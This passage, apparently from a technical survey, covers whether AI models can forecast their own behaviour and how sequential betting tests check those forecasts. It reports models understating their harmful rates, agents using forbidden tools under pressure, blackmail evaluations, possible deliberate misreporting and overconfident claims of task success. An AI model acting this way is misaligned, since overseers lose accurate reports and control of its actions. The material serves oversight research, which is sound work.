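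| Other models' measured rates | – | – | 0.53 (average rate) |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. With the exact questions, self-forecasts scored 0.03 lower than the generic-agent control (95% confidence interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher), so self-forecasts are unlikely to have an advantage of more than a few hundredths.

When asked directly about sycophancy, Llama 3.3 70B forecast a rate of 0% for every subject, so the direct question was useless. Its forecasts from the exact questions correlated at 0.20 with its measured rates. The other models' average rate, which requires no answer from Llama, correlated at 0.37.

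Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour gave a correlation of 0.22, better than asking for a rate. Blandfort and Pawar also ran each model in new scenarios that another model wrote from the description. This method scored only 0.14 overall, but its 0.56 on the blackmail evaluation was the highest of any method. When the scenario writer also saw the original prompts, the blackmail score fell to 0.27. The new scenarios copied the email format but rarely recreated the pressure that led to the harmful choice.

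Other studies also find that general self-descriptions predict behaviour poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of their own verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote, although the confidence interval ran from −0.23 to 0.47. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that for several traits, higher self-ratings were associated with less of the corresponding behaviour.

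The format of the question affects such results. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that models' stated preferences agreed much better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios when the models could give a neutral answer to the abstract question. Allowing neutral answers in the scenarios instead brought the correlation close to zero or below it. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, slang, anonymity and indirect questions improved a few models' forecasts, but none did so across the group.

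### Whose behaviour the forecasts describe

Averaging other models' forecasts cancels individual errors, which gives the average an unfair advantage over a single model's forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's forecasts from the exact questions against every model's behaviour. If the forecasts contained private information, they should fit the forecaster's own behaviour best. The forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the forecaster's own rates and 0.25 with other models' rates.

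This result means little if all the models behave alike, since there is then nothing private to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's rates is specific to that model:

specific share = 1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about 0.04 for MMLU accuracy and 0.10 for choosing wrong answers for points, but about 0.97 for breaking airline policy. It is an upper limit on self-knowledge, because a model may have stable habits that it can't report.

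The airline evaluation has only seven test conditions, so unrelated forecasts would have correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.4 around zero. The average of 0.11 for self-forecasts there is weak evidence in either direction. The bias evaluation is more informative, with 33 conditions and a specific share of 0.76. Self-forecasts from the exact questions scored 0.26 on it, the same as the generic-agent control.

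After removing what the other models' average rates explain, a small correlation of 0.12 remained for self-forecasts from the exact questions (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly from the bias and sycophancy evaluations. For forecasts from a description, the remaining correlation was 0.04, which is consistent with zero. The 0.12 could partly reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the questions well in ways that the other models' behaviour doesn't reflect.

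In a further experiment, models saw the exact MMLU questions and predicted another named model's accuracy. Their forecasts fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). This suggests that some model-specific information might come from models partly working out their own answers as they read the questions, even when the forecast is about another model. But this experiment used the tuning data, and the related advantage for self-forecasts did not hold up on the test set.

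### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" did change the level of the forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by an average of 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 points when they had the exact questions. On MMLU accuracy, where a high rate is good, forecasts from a description were 7 points higher for the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had correctly predicted beforehand that self-forecasts would understate the measured rates.

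The shift was largest relative to real behaviour on PropensityBench, which measures whether agents use forbidden tools under increasing pressure. Every model forecast 0% from the description, but on average the models used a forbidden tool in about 42% of cases.

Models often appear to treat a question about themselves as a question about what they should do. Blandfort and Pawar found that 72% of answers were exactly 0 when the question was about "you", compared with 49% when they changed only the subject to AI agents in general. Describing the behaviour more fully could make this worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for choosing the highest-scoring answer fell from 75% to 0% when the prompt explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

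But the generic question is not always more accurate. For this behaviour, forecasts from a description were 2 points too low about the model itself and 31 points too high about AI agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, the average absolute error was 25 points for self-forecasts and 27 for the generic-agent control. The generic question removed much of the average understatement, but partly by adding overstatements.

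### What scale did not change

The three frontier models were no better at forecasting their own rates from a description than the six smaller ones. The difference in correlation was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate advantage is possible. Blandfort and Pawar expected to rule out an advantage of more than 0.05 but could not.

Two more of their pre-registered claims failed. They had expected the self-specific signal to be concentrated in PropensityBench and MMLU accuracy, where the advantage in fitting the forecaster's own behaviour was about 0.2 on the tuning data. On the test set it was −0.11 and 0.03, respectively. They had also expected the exact questions to help when another model wrote new scenarios, but the improvement disappeared. Of the thirteen claims, nine held in full and one in part.

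The comparison of large and small models uses only four evaluations, because some frontier models almost never misbehaved in the agentic ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, took no harmful action in 480 runs of the blackmail evaluation at either reasoning setting. A correlation can't be computed for a model that always behaves well, so the study drops it even if its 0% forecasts are right. Blandfort and Pawar also could not tell whether such models behaved well because they recognised a test, or whether inaccurate forecasts reflected ignorance or deliberate misreporting. Their evaluations are public, which should have made forecasting easier. They tested only low-effort reasoning.

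### Training that moves its own target

If models lack this knowledge, a developer might train them on records of their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. Each training example contained several yes/no questions of one kind and a prompt to predict how many of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate.

Training a model to forecast its own behaviour is difficult because the training changes the model. Suppose a model says "yes" to 60% of a set of questions and learns to forecast 60%, but the training lowers its real rate to 45%. The forecast then describes the model as it was before training. Training on the new rate may change the behaviour again, and the process settles only if further training leaves the behaviour unchanged.

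Blandfort and Pawar measured each model's tendency to endorse a behaviour more often when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The training moved this gap by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B, but by only 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. Forecasts of the gap for new kinds of question became much more accurate in every model. In Llama, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama partly describes its old behaviour. This does not fit well with their table, where, as labelled, its forecasts have a correlation of 0.93 with its new behaviour and only 0.74 with its old behaviour.

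Training can also make a model's behaviour easier for everyone to predict. After training, the correlation between Llama's self-forecasts and its behaviour on the bias evaluation rose by 0.22. The correlation between its behaviour and other models' average rates also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge. The gains did not spread consistently to other evaluations.

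Predicting the effects of training is also hard. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) asked models whether training them on a given dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. It scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a random case where the increase occurs above one where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models' self-forecasts scored 0.448. A simple statistical model scored 0.801 by combining an AI's assessment of the data, the AI model's tendencies before training, and how often each kind of misbehaviour had increased in other training runs. The self-forecasters were weaker models than the outside forecasters, so their low score may reflect weak forecasting in general.

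### Testing a forecast of a rate

None of these studies tested the forecasts sequentially. To do so, a tester has to decide what a stated rate implies about individual outcomes. A forecast of 50% implies about 10 occurrences in 20 trials, but it doesn't determine how much that number should vary.

If 20 trials are independent and each has a 50% chance of the behaviour, the count follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 2.2. The binomial model is reasonable for repeated answers to one prompt in fresh contexts, which *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as independent trials with a fixed probability. It can be badly wrong when the prompts differ. Suppose a model always shows the behaviour on half the questions in a large pool and never on the other half. If the tester draws two questions at random and asks each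 ten times, the count will be 0, 10 or 20, with a standard deviation of 7.1, and a binomial test will often reject a correct forecast of 50%.

A betting test can avoid the binomial assumption. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, multiply the capital after each outcome by

1 + λ(X − p),

where p is the forecast rate, λ is a stake that the tester chose beforehand, and X is the outcome. X can be 1 or 0 for a single trial, or the observed rate in a batch of related trials. With two questions asked ten times each, the tester can treat each question's ten answers as one outcome. The test assumes only that the expected value of X, given earlier outcomes, equals p.

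For harmful behaviour, a tester usually cares only about forecasts that are too low, so the null hypothesis is that the true rate a is at most the forecast p. With a positive stake λ, the expected multiplier under this hypothesis, 1 + λ(a − p), is at most 1, so the usual threshold of 20 applies. The stake must not exceed 1/p, or the capital could become negative.

Suppose a model forecasts that it will misuse a tool in 5% of tasks. Adding the flattering shift of 15 points gives a bet on 20%. For a yes/no outcome, this is the same bet as in the refusal game. Each task with misuse multiplies the capital by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each task without misuse multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. The corresponding stake λ is 3.16.

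In this invented record, the model misuses the tool in tasks 3, 8, 12 and 16:

| Tasks completed | Cases of misuse | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 4 | 32.6 |

The tester can reject the forecast after the sixteenth task. If the true rate is 20%, the capital grows fast enough to reach 20 after about 21 tasks.

The tester could instead base the bet on the model's forecast for AI agents in general. As in the refusal game, a bet that is too high can make the test miss a real error. Splitting the capital between several bets, such as 10%, 20% and 40%, gives some protection against this.

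The tester can also choose which condition to examine next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses similar bets to look for groups of inputs on which a system performs below a required level. The auditor can move towards groups that look worse as results arrive, and in the paper's experiments it sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 observations. A tester of self-forecasts could start with many kinds of task and concentrate on those with the most misuse. Rejection would show that the model understated its rate for at least one kind of task, but not that its forecasts were too low on average.

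To test an average over a fixed list of tasks, the tester should take them in random order. Suppose a model forecasts that at most 10 of 200 tasks will involve misuse, and 6 of the first 50 do. The forecast allows only 4 more in the remaining 150, so the rate to bet against falls from 5% to 2.7%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas update the rate this way after every observation. An eleventh case would refute the forecast. This test would be too strict if the model had forecast only an expected rate of 5%, because the actual count could exceed 10 by chance. *CELEUS* (2026) uses anytime-valid tests to estimate a language model's average error, but not to check the model's forecasts about itself.

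### Forecasts of 0% and 100%

One occurrence of the behaviour refutes a forecast of exactly 0%, just as one error refutes a forecast of 100%. If the behaviour never occurs, a tester betting against 0% keeps the starting capital of 1 but gains no evidence that the rate is zero.

Rejecting a forecast of 0% after one occurrence is too strict for Blandfort and Pawar's study, because the models had to answer with a whole percentage. A model with an estimate of 0.3% would have had to round it to 0%. A single grading error could also cause the test to reject a correct forecast of 0%. A more reasonable null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 0.5%, provided the grader's false alarms are much rarer than that.

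With a bet on 5%, each occurrence then multiplies the capital by 10 and each non-occurrence multiplies it by 0.955, so two occurrences in the first 36 trials are enough to pass 20. On PropensityBench, where the models forecast 0% and the average rate was about 42%, a tester could bet on 40%. One occurrence in the first three trials would then be enough, and a tester who drew each scenario at random would see at least one about 80% of the time.

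### Correlation and calibration

These tests check the level of a forecast, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's main score checks whether forecasts rise and fall with behaviour. A forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other, as in this invented sycophancy example:

| Subject | Measured rate | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Astronomy | 20% | 5% | 25% |
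| History | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Law | 40% | 15% | 25% |

Forecaster C has a correlation of 1, but its forecasts are all too low, by 17.5 points on average. Forecaster D has a correlation of 0 but a smaller average error of 10 points. Like Forecaster A in the earlier refusal example, D is calibrated over all cases combined, but a tester who keeps a separate account for each subject would eventually find its errors.

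The right measure depends on how the forecast will be used. A developer could use C's forecasts to decide where to test first, because they rank the subjects correctly. But the developer needs an accurate rate to decide whether a model is safe enough to use in law, and C's forecast of 15% would be dangerously low.

### Why success with refusals does not carry over

The models in Gondil's study predicted 80% to 96% of their refusals and answers correctly, whereas the average correlation in Blandfort and Pawar's study was only 0.04. One difference is that Gondil's models saw the exact request. Giving the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study the exact questions raised the average correlation to 0.24. A detailed account of how the evaluation worked, without the questions, did not help.

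The range of cases also affects how hard prediction is. Gondil's requests ran from harmless to clearly harmful, so a simple rule based on harm level could predict most outcomes. The sycophancy conditions all involve the same kind of pressure and differ only in academic subject, so a forecaster has to detect small differences in rate. Gondil's models faced a similar task with requests they refused in some wordings but not others, and their predictions were much worse on those requests.

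Predicting one answer may also be a different skill from knowing a general tendency. Blandfort and Pawar used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues, which teaches models to predict properties of single answers. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but when it forecast rates from a description, the correlation rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model can work out a single answer while it processes the prompt, whereas no single prompt contains the model's rate of a behaviour over many situations. This is a hypothesis, since they did not examine the models' internal activations.

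It also cannot explain everything, because the forecasts from exact questions were already averages of predictions about single outcomes. Some of those outcomes depended on more than the next answer. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model had to predict its reply to a user's objection. In the airline evaluation, it saw only the opening situation, but the real conversation could continue for 40 steps.

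## Tool calls and task success: agents' forecasts with delayed outcomes

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, and at most of them it calls an outside tool, such as a search engine or a code runner. It can forecast its next tool call, and the tester learns the outcome almost at once. It can also forecast whether it will finish the task, but that outcome may take minutes or days. By then the agent has often made several more forecasts, so simply multiplying e-values no longer works.

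### The next tool call

Models that reason before they act often settle on a tool long before they stop reasoning. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used this to make agents faster, since waiting for tools took 16% to 37% of running time in its tests. Just after Qwen3-32B starts to reason, the program copies the model's state and forces the copy to write a tool call immediately. The original goes on reasoning and later makes its own call. If the two calls match, the tool has already started running.

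Across five benchmarks, the copy named the right tool 74.6% to 99.6% of the time. Predicting the exact call, including details such as the search query, was much harder. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the copy got these details right 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% four-fifths of the way through, and 97.5% at the end.

The accuracies for tool names need a baseline, because if an agent nearly always begins with a web search, always guessing "search" will do just as well. The method also cannot forecast that the model will call no tool. On 11 turns of a customer-service benchmark, the original model made no call. Bai, Lv and colleagues count nine of the copy's calls on those turns as useful corrections, because the original model should have made them, but those nine calls were wrong as forecasts of what it would do.

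The probability the copy assigns to the tool name can serve as its forecast, since it does not state one in words. On GAIA, this probability averaged 0.90 when the prediction was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. On the customer-service benchmark with reasoning turned off, it was about 0.98 in both cases, so it did not help identify errors. If the GAIA averages correspond to the 98.3% tool-name accuracy on that benchmark, the overall average was 0.89 and the copy was underconfident. A tester who treated 0.89 as a constant forecast and bet on 98.3% would need about 47 calls to show the underconfidence.

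### A PIT for a choice of tools

The randomised PIT requires ordered outcomes, but tools have no natural order. In *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Ng and Ciletti order the categories from least to most probable. The tester then draws the PIT from the interval of the category that occurs, as with the number of search calls. They developed the test for a classical sequence predictor, but note that the proof of uniformity works for any black-box model.

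Low PIT values now correspond to tools the model rated improbable. If it is overconfident about its favourite tool, it will use those tools more often than it forecast, and the values will cluster near 0. One bet that Ng and Ciletti describe is κu^(κ−1), where u is the PIT and κ is a positive number. With κ = ½ this is 1/(2√u), which is largest when u is low. The tester can avoid the random number by using the bet's average over the interval from a to b, which is 1/(√a + √b).

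| Next call | Forecast | PIT interval | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5% | 0 to 0.05 | 4.47 |
| Code runner | 10% | 0.05 to 0.15 | 1.64 |
| Calculator | 25% | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Web search | 60% | 0.40 to 1 | 0.61 |

If the forecast is right, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 4.47 + 0.10 × 1.64 + 0.25 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.61 = 1. The main reason to use a PIT here is that the same bet works on the next turn even if the agent has forty tools to choose from. If the tester suspects a particular error, such as too many searches, a more efficient multiplier is the tester's probability for the chosen tool divided by the model's, as in the refusal game.

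Ng and Ciletti's formula adds up the probabilities of all categories strictly less probable than the observed one, so it mishandles ties. If two tools each have a forecast of 50%, both would get the interval from 0 to 0.5, and a calibrated model would fail. To avoid this, the tester should choose an order for tied tools in advance. A miscalibrated model can also produce a flat histogram, because the errors of different forecasts can cancel, as they did in the example with full and partial refusals.

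### Will the task succeed?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. A companion post, *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?*, gives early results for fifteen Llama, GPT and Claude models, which forecast their success before attempting Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers used only models that do not reason before answering, or turned the reasoning off, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast.

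More capable models were generally no better at these forecasts, although Barkan and colleagues found some improvement within the Claude family. On longer tasks, several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked. Some models, but not all, lowered their forecasts after failing earlier in the same conversation.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts made at different stages of longer programming tasks. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent has to change several files of an existing program. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the record so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, either with a neutral prompt or with instructions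 to look for bugs.

The table shows the average forecasts. Some of them come from adding the published overconfidence to the success rate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

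In the study's neutral review of finished work, Gemini predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Its forecasts before the work were further off, averaging 99%.

Claude's average forecasts at the halfway and three-quarter marks were the closest to the true success rate, each ten points off. Its confidence fell in 97% of tasks, by about as much in those that succeeded as in those that failed, so the close match did not come from learning which tasks were going badly. In all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than neutral reviews did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 compared with 0.51 to 0.58. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

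A constant forecast equal to each model's success rate would have had a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from forecasts made before or after the work were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, so a developer who knew only the success rate would have forecast better. Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT it lowered the forecasts almost equally for good and bad solutions, so a developer could get the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from each forecast.

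A sequential test would detect errors this large very quickly. Suppose Gemini gave a forecast of exactly 77% for every task and the tester bet on 22%. Each failure would multiply the capital by 0.78/0.23 = 3.39 and each success by 0.22/0.77 = 0.29. The growth rate is

0.22 × ln 0.29 + 0.78 × ln 3.39 = 0.68,

so the capital would reach 20 after about five tasks. Three failures in a row would be enough, and these would open 47% of runs. The tester would not have to know the success rate, since a bet on 50% would take only about six tasks. With the best bet, the same calculation gives about 10 tasks for GPT's neutral reviews and 13 for Claude's. Real forecasts vary from task to task, and many of Gemini's were close to 100%, where a single failure is nearly conclusive. Claude's average of 17% at the three-quarter mark was so much closer to the truth that the test would need almost all 100 tasks.

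### Training an agent to forecast its own failure

Training can remove most of this overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. At every step the agent chose an action and stated its confidence c that it would eventually complete the task. Training rewarded success and also gave each step a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The second reward is highest on average when c equals the true probability of success.

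The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. As Hathidara notes, much of this came from learning the base rate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. (About 20% of attempts succeeded, but the failed ones lasted longer.)

Discrimination also improved, with the AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Most of the gain came from recognising difficult tasks earlier. Before training, the agent's most likely first answer was exactly 50% on each of 64 tasks. After training, its first forecasts separated easier tasks from harder ones, but it was little better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after). In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, however,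 forecasts of individual attempts did improve in the early steps.

A developer could use the trained agent's forecasts to decide which tasks to give it, but the forecasts would help less in deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again.

### Results that arrive late

The programming tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' study took up to about 15 minutes each, so a developer would normally run many at once, and agents would make some forecasts before the results of earlier ones arrived. A forecast has a lag of h if its result arrives in time for the h-th forecast after it. For example, daily forecasts of the weather three days ahead have a lag of 3. The tests described so far assume a lag of 1, where each result arrives before the next forecast.

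Suppose an agent starts two tasks that depend on the same server, which has a 50% chance of breaking down, so the tasks will either both succeed or both fail. The agent gives each a 50% chance of success, which is correct given what it can know at the time. A tester who bets as if the chance of failure were 80% multiplies the capital by 1.6 for each failure and 0.4 for each success. The two bets together multiply it by 2.56 if both tasks fail and 0.16 if both succeed, an average of 1.36. The tester expects a profit even though both forecasts are right, so the product of the two factors is not an e-value.

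Arnold and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the forecasts into h interleaved series. With a lag of 3, forecasts 1, 4, 7 and so on form one series, forecasts 2, 5, 8 another, and forecasts 3, 6, 9 the last. Within a series, each result arrives before the next forecast, so the tester can multiply the e-values as usual. The tester keeps a separate capital for each series and averages them:

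e_T = (1/h) × (sum over the h series of the product of their e-values up to time T).

This average is an e-value at any time fixed in advance, however closely the series depend on one another, but the tester still can't stop freely. In the server example, each task starts its own series. If the first task fails, the tester waits for the second, which must also fail, and ends with 1.6. If the first succeeds, the tester stops at once. The second account still holds 1, so the average is 0.7, whereas waiting for the second task would have lowered it to 0.4. The expected final capital is then 1.15, so the tester again expects a profit even though the forecasts are correct.

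The tester can prevent this by also counting the next h − 1 results after deciding to stop. Those results belong to forecasts that were already outstanding, and news about one task may have revealed something about them. In the example, the tester would then have to wait for the second task in either case, and the expected capital would be exactly 1.

A tester who wants to raise an alarm immediately can use a higher threshold instead. The tester records the highest capital that each series has reached, averages these h peaks, and rejects calibration when the average reaches

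e ln(h) / α,

where e is about 2.718 and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. At the 5% level the threshold is 60 for a lag of 3, 97 for a lag of 6 and 135 for a lag of 12, instead of 20. The proof starts from Ville's inequality, by which one divided by the peak of a series is a valid p-value. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang showed that the harmonic mean of h p-values, multiplied by e ln h, is also a valid p-value, whatever the dependence between them. One divided by the average peak is exactly this harmonic mean.

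Delayed outcomes increase the number of tasks the test needs. If the developer always has ten tasks running, the threshold rises from 20 to 125 and each series receives only one task in ten. Detecting that a forecast of 77% is wrong when the true rate is 22% would then take about 50 tasks instead of five, assuming the series are independent. The developer could instead run the tasks in batches of ten, wait for all ten results, and multiply the capital by the average of their e-values, as with the three wordings of one request. The threshold then stays at 20 and the test needs three or four batches, but each batch takes as long as its slowest task.

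In either design, the tester should process the results in the order the agent made the forecasts. If failures take longer than successes, the earliest results to arrive will contain too many successes, and accurate forecasts will look too pessimistic.

### Inflation up to a year ahead

No study seems to have used the lagged test on AI agents, but *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied it to inflation forecasts, which have much longer delays. Nine statistical models made monthly forecasts of annual inflation in the United States, the Euro Area and Switzerland, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. The 12-month forecasts had to be split into twelve series. The Euro Area had only 175 months of one-month forecasts and slightly fewer at longer horizons, so each of its twelve series had about 14 results.

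The one-month forecasts have a lag of 1, so they show how the test performs without a delay. One model, a dynamic factor model, summarises many economic indicators in a few common trends. In the Euro Area, the capital bet against it stayed near 1 until late 2022, then climbed to around 10 million because inflation had become much less predictable than the forecasts implied. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the whole period detected no problem (p = 0.815). In the United States, the same kind of model gave ranges that were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. The capital rose to about 10,000 and then fell, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test again detected no problem (p = 0.97).

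At longer horizons, only large errors remained easy to detect. To reject 12-month forecasts at the 1% level, the capital must reach about 675 instead of 100. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together, were so overconfident about US inflation during the 2008–2009 financial crisis that the capital reached between 10^15 and 10^36, depending on the version and the horizon. But the dynamic factor model's six-month forecasts for the United States produced only a modest rise in capital during that crisis, and strong evidence against them did not appear until 2021.

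The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test sometimes rejected calibration when the lagged e-values did not. For 12-month forecasts of Euro Area inflation based on a rolling average, for instance, the test's p-value was 0.01 while the capital stayed flat. Grob and colleagues attribute such results to the e-values' loss of power. But the test's p-value may be too small, because the test assumes independent values and annual inflation in neighbouring months reflects mostly the same price changes.

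The German weather data also indicate how much a delay slows a test. Arnold and colleagues tested the uncorrected wind forecasts for Helgoland until the capital passed 100 million. This took 27 days of betting for forecasts one day ahead, 416 for two days and 1,428 for three. The longer forecasts may also have been less badly calibrated, which would explain part of the difference.

### Changes of confidence during a task

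An agent that states its confidence at every step makes many forecasts of a single event, and all of them stay unresolved until the task ends. Multiplying their e-values would be a serious mistake. If the agent says 77% at five steps and then fails, the tester in the earlier example would multiply the capital by 3.39 five times, a total factor of 448 from one failure.

The tester can bet on the changes in confidence instead. Let c_t be the agent's forecast at step t. If every forecast is the correct probability of success given the history so far, the expected value of the next forecast is the current one:

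E(c_{t+1} | history up to step t) = c_t.

The forecasts are then a martingale, which means that confidence may rise after a passed test or fall after an error message, but must not drift in a predictable direction. If an agent's confidence reliably falls from 80% to 60%, at least one of those forecasts is wrong.

To bet on a fall, the tester multiplies the capital at each step by

1 + λ(c_t − c_{t+1}),

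where λ is a stake chosen before the new forecast. It can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − c_t), the point at which a jump to 100% would wipe out the capital. The result of the task counts as a final forecast of 0% or 100%. In this invented example, the tester has seen in a pilot run that confidence usually falls, and always stakes half the maximum.

| Step | Confidence | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
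| 1 | 80% | – | 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 55% | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.06 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 35% | 1.15 | 1.90 |
| Result: failure | 0% | 1.27 | 2.41 |

If the task had succeeded, the last multiplier would have been 0.5 and the final capital 0.95. The tester could instead have declined to bet on the result and kept the 1.90. Five tasks like this, run one after another, would bring the capital to 24.5, and the tester could reject the forecasts without knowing whether the agent had completed any of the tasks.

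*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops this idea for whole distributions and shows that a tester can ignore the outcome. Such a test mainly checks whether the forecaster updates coherently, so an agent that forecasts a 77% chance of success at every step would pass however often it failed.

Betting at every step is not always more powerful than betting once. The extra bets help when the confidence moves in a pattern that the tester can predict. But if the tester always stakes the maximum on a fall in confidence, the multipliers are (1 − c_{t+1})/(1 − c_t), and their product is (1 − Y)/(1 − c_1), the same as the tester would get by staking everything on failure at the first step.

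Kaddour and colleagues' averages suggest such a pattern. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 37% to 17% during the work. Each average covers all 100 tasks, so calibrated forecasts would have averaged 27% each time. If every task followed this average path, bets at half the maximum stake would bring the capital to 20 after about eight tasks, before counting any results. Barkan and colleagues found growing overconfidence, which suggests that other agents may drift the other way, so a tester should learn the direction from a pilot run.

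The argument assumes that the agent retains all its earlier information at each step. Some agents discard or summarise earlier parts of a long conversation to save space, so their confidence could drift even if each forecast is correct given the information that remains.

### Using step scores to stop a failing run

Developers can also use sequential tests to decide whether to continue with a particular run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, take scores from a verifier, a separate model that rates the agent's work after every step. Their null hypothesis is that the current run will succeed, and the test statistic is

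M_t = (probability of the scores so far in failed runs) / (probability of the same scores in successful runs).

They estimate this ratio by training a simple classifier on past runs to predict success from the scores. Suppose 80% of runs succeed, but the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure (the probability of failure divided by the probability of success) have risen from 0.25 to 4, so M_t is 4/0.25 = 16.

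If the ratio were exact, M_t would be a test martingale for successful runs, and stopping a run when M_t reaches 20 would interrupt at most 5% of the runs that were going to succeed. Because the ratio is an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest value of M_t in each of a separate group of successful runs and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 successful runs. Across six datasets and three agents, the method detected more failures than thresholds on the raw or recalibrated scores did. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

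An alarm from E-valuator means that the current run resembles past failures. It is not evidence that the verifier is miscalibrated, since the scores don't have to be probabilities. A developer could therefore use the agent's own stated confidence as the score. If that confidence were calibrated and started at 80%, M_t would reach 20 when the confidence fell to about 17%. But the method is useful only if scores differ between successful and failed runs. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT's and Claude's confidence fell by similar amounts in both, so M_t would usually stay close to 1 and give the developer little basis for choosing which runs to stop.

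## Forecasts in deployment: detecting when a stable record changes

A developer may test a model's self-forecasts before release and find them good enough, but the model can change afterwards. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update their models under unchanged names. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) can also change behaviour without any retraining. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes PITMonitor, a test for such changes. Its null hypothesis is that the PIT values are independent draws from a single distribution, whatever that distribution is. A model whose forecasts are always wrong in the same way therefore raises no alarm, although a test for uniform PIT values would eventually detect the error.

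### Ranking each PIT value among the earlier ones

The tester doesn't know the distribution of the PIT values, so there are no fair odds for betting on them directly. PITMonitor bets on their ranks instead. If the tenth PIT value is the second highest so far, its rank from the bottom is 9, and the tester draws a random number between 0.8 and 0.9. In general,

p_t = (R_t − 1 + V_t) / t,

where R_t is the rank of the newest value among the first t and V_t is a random number between 0 and 1. The result is called a conformal p-value.

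Under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the first t values is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. The newest value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to t, so p_t is uniform. Suppose a model's answers are always longer than it predicts, so every PIT value falls between 0.8 and 1. The newest value is still as likely to be the lowest as the highest. If the answers later get shorter and the PIT values drop to around 0.5, the new values rank below all the old ones and the p-values cluster near 0.

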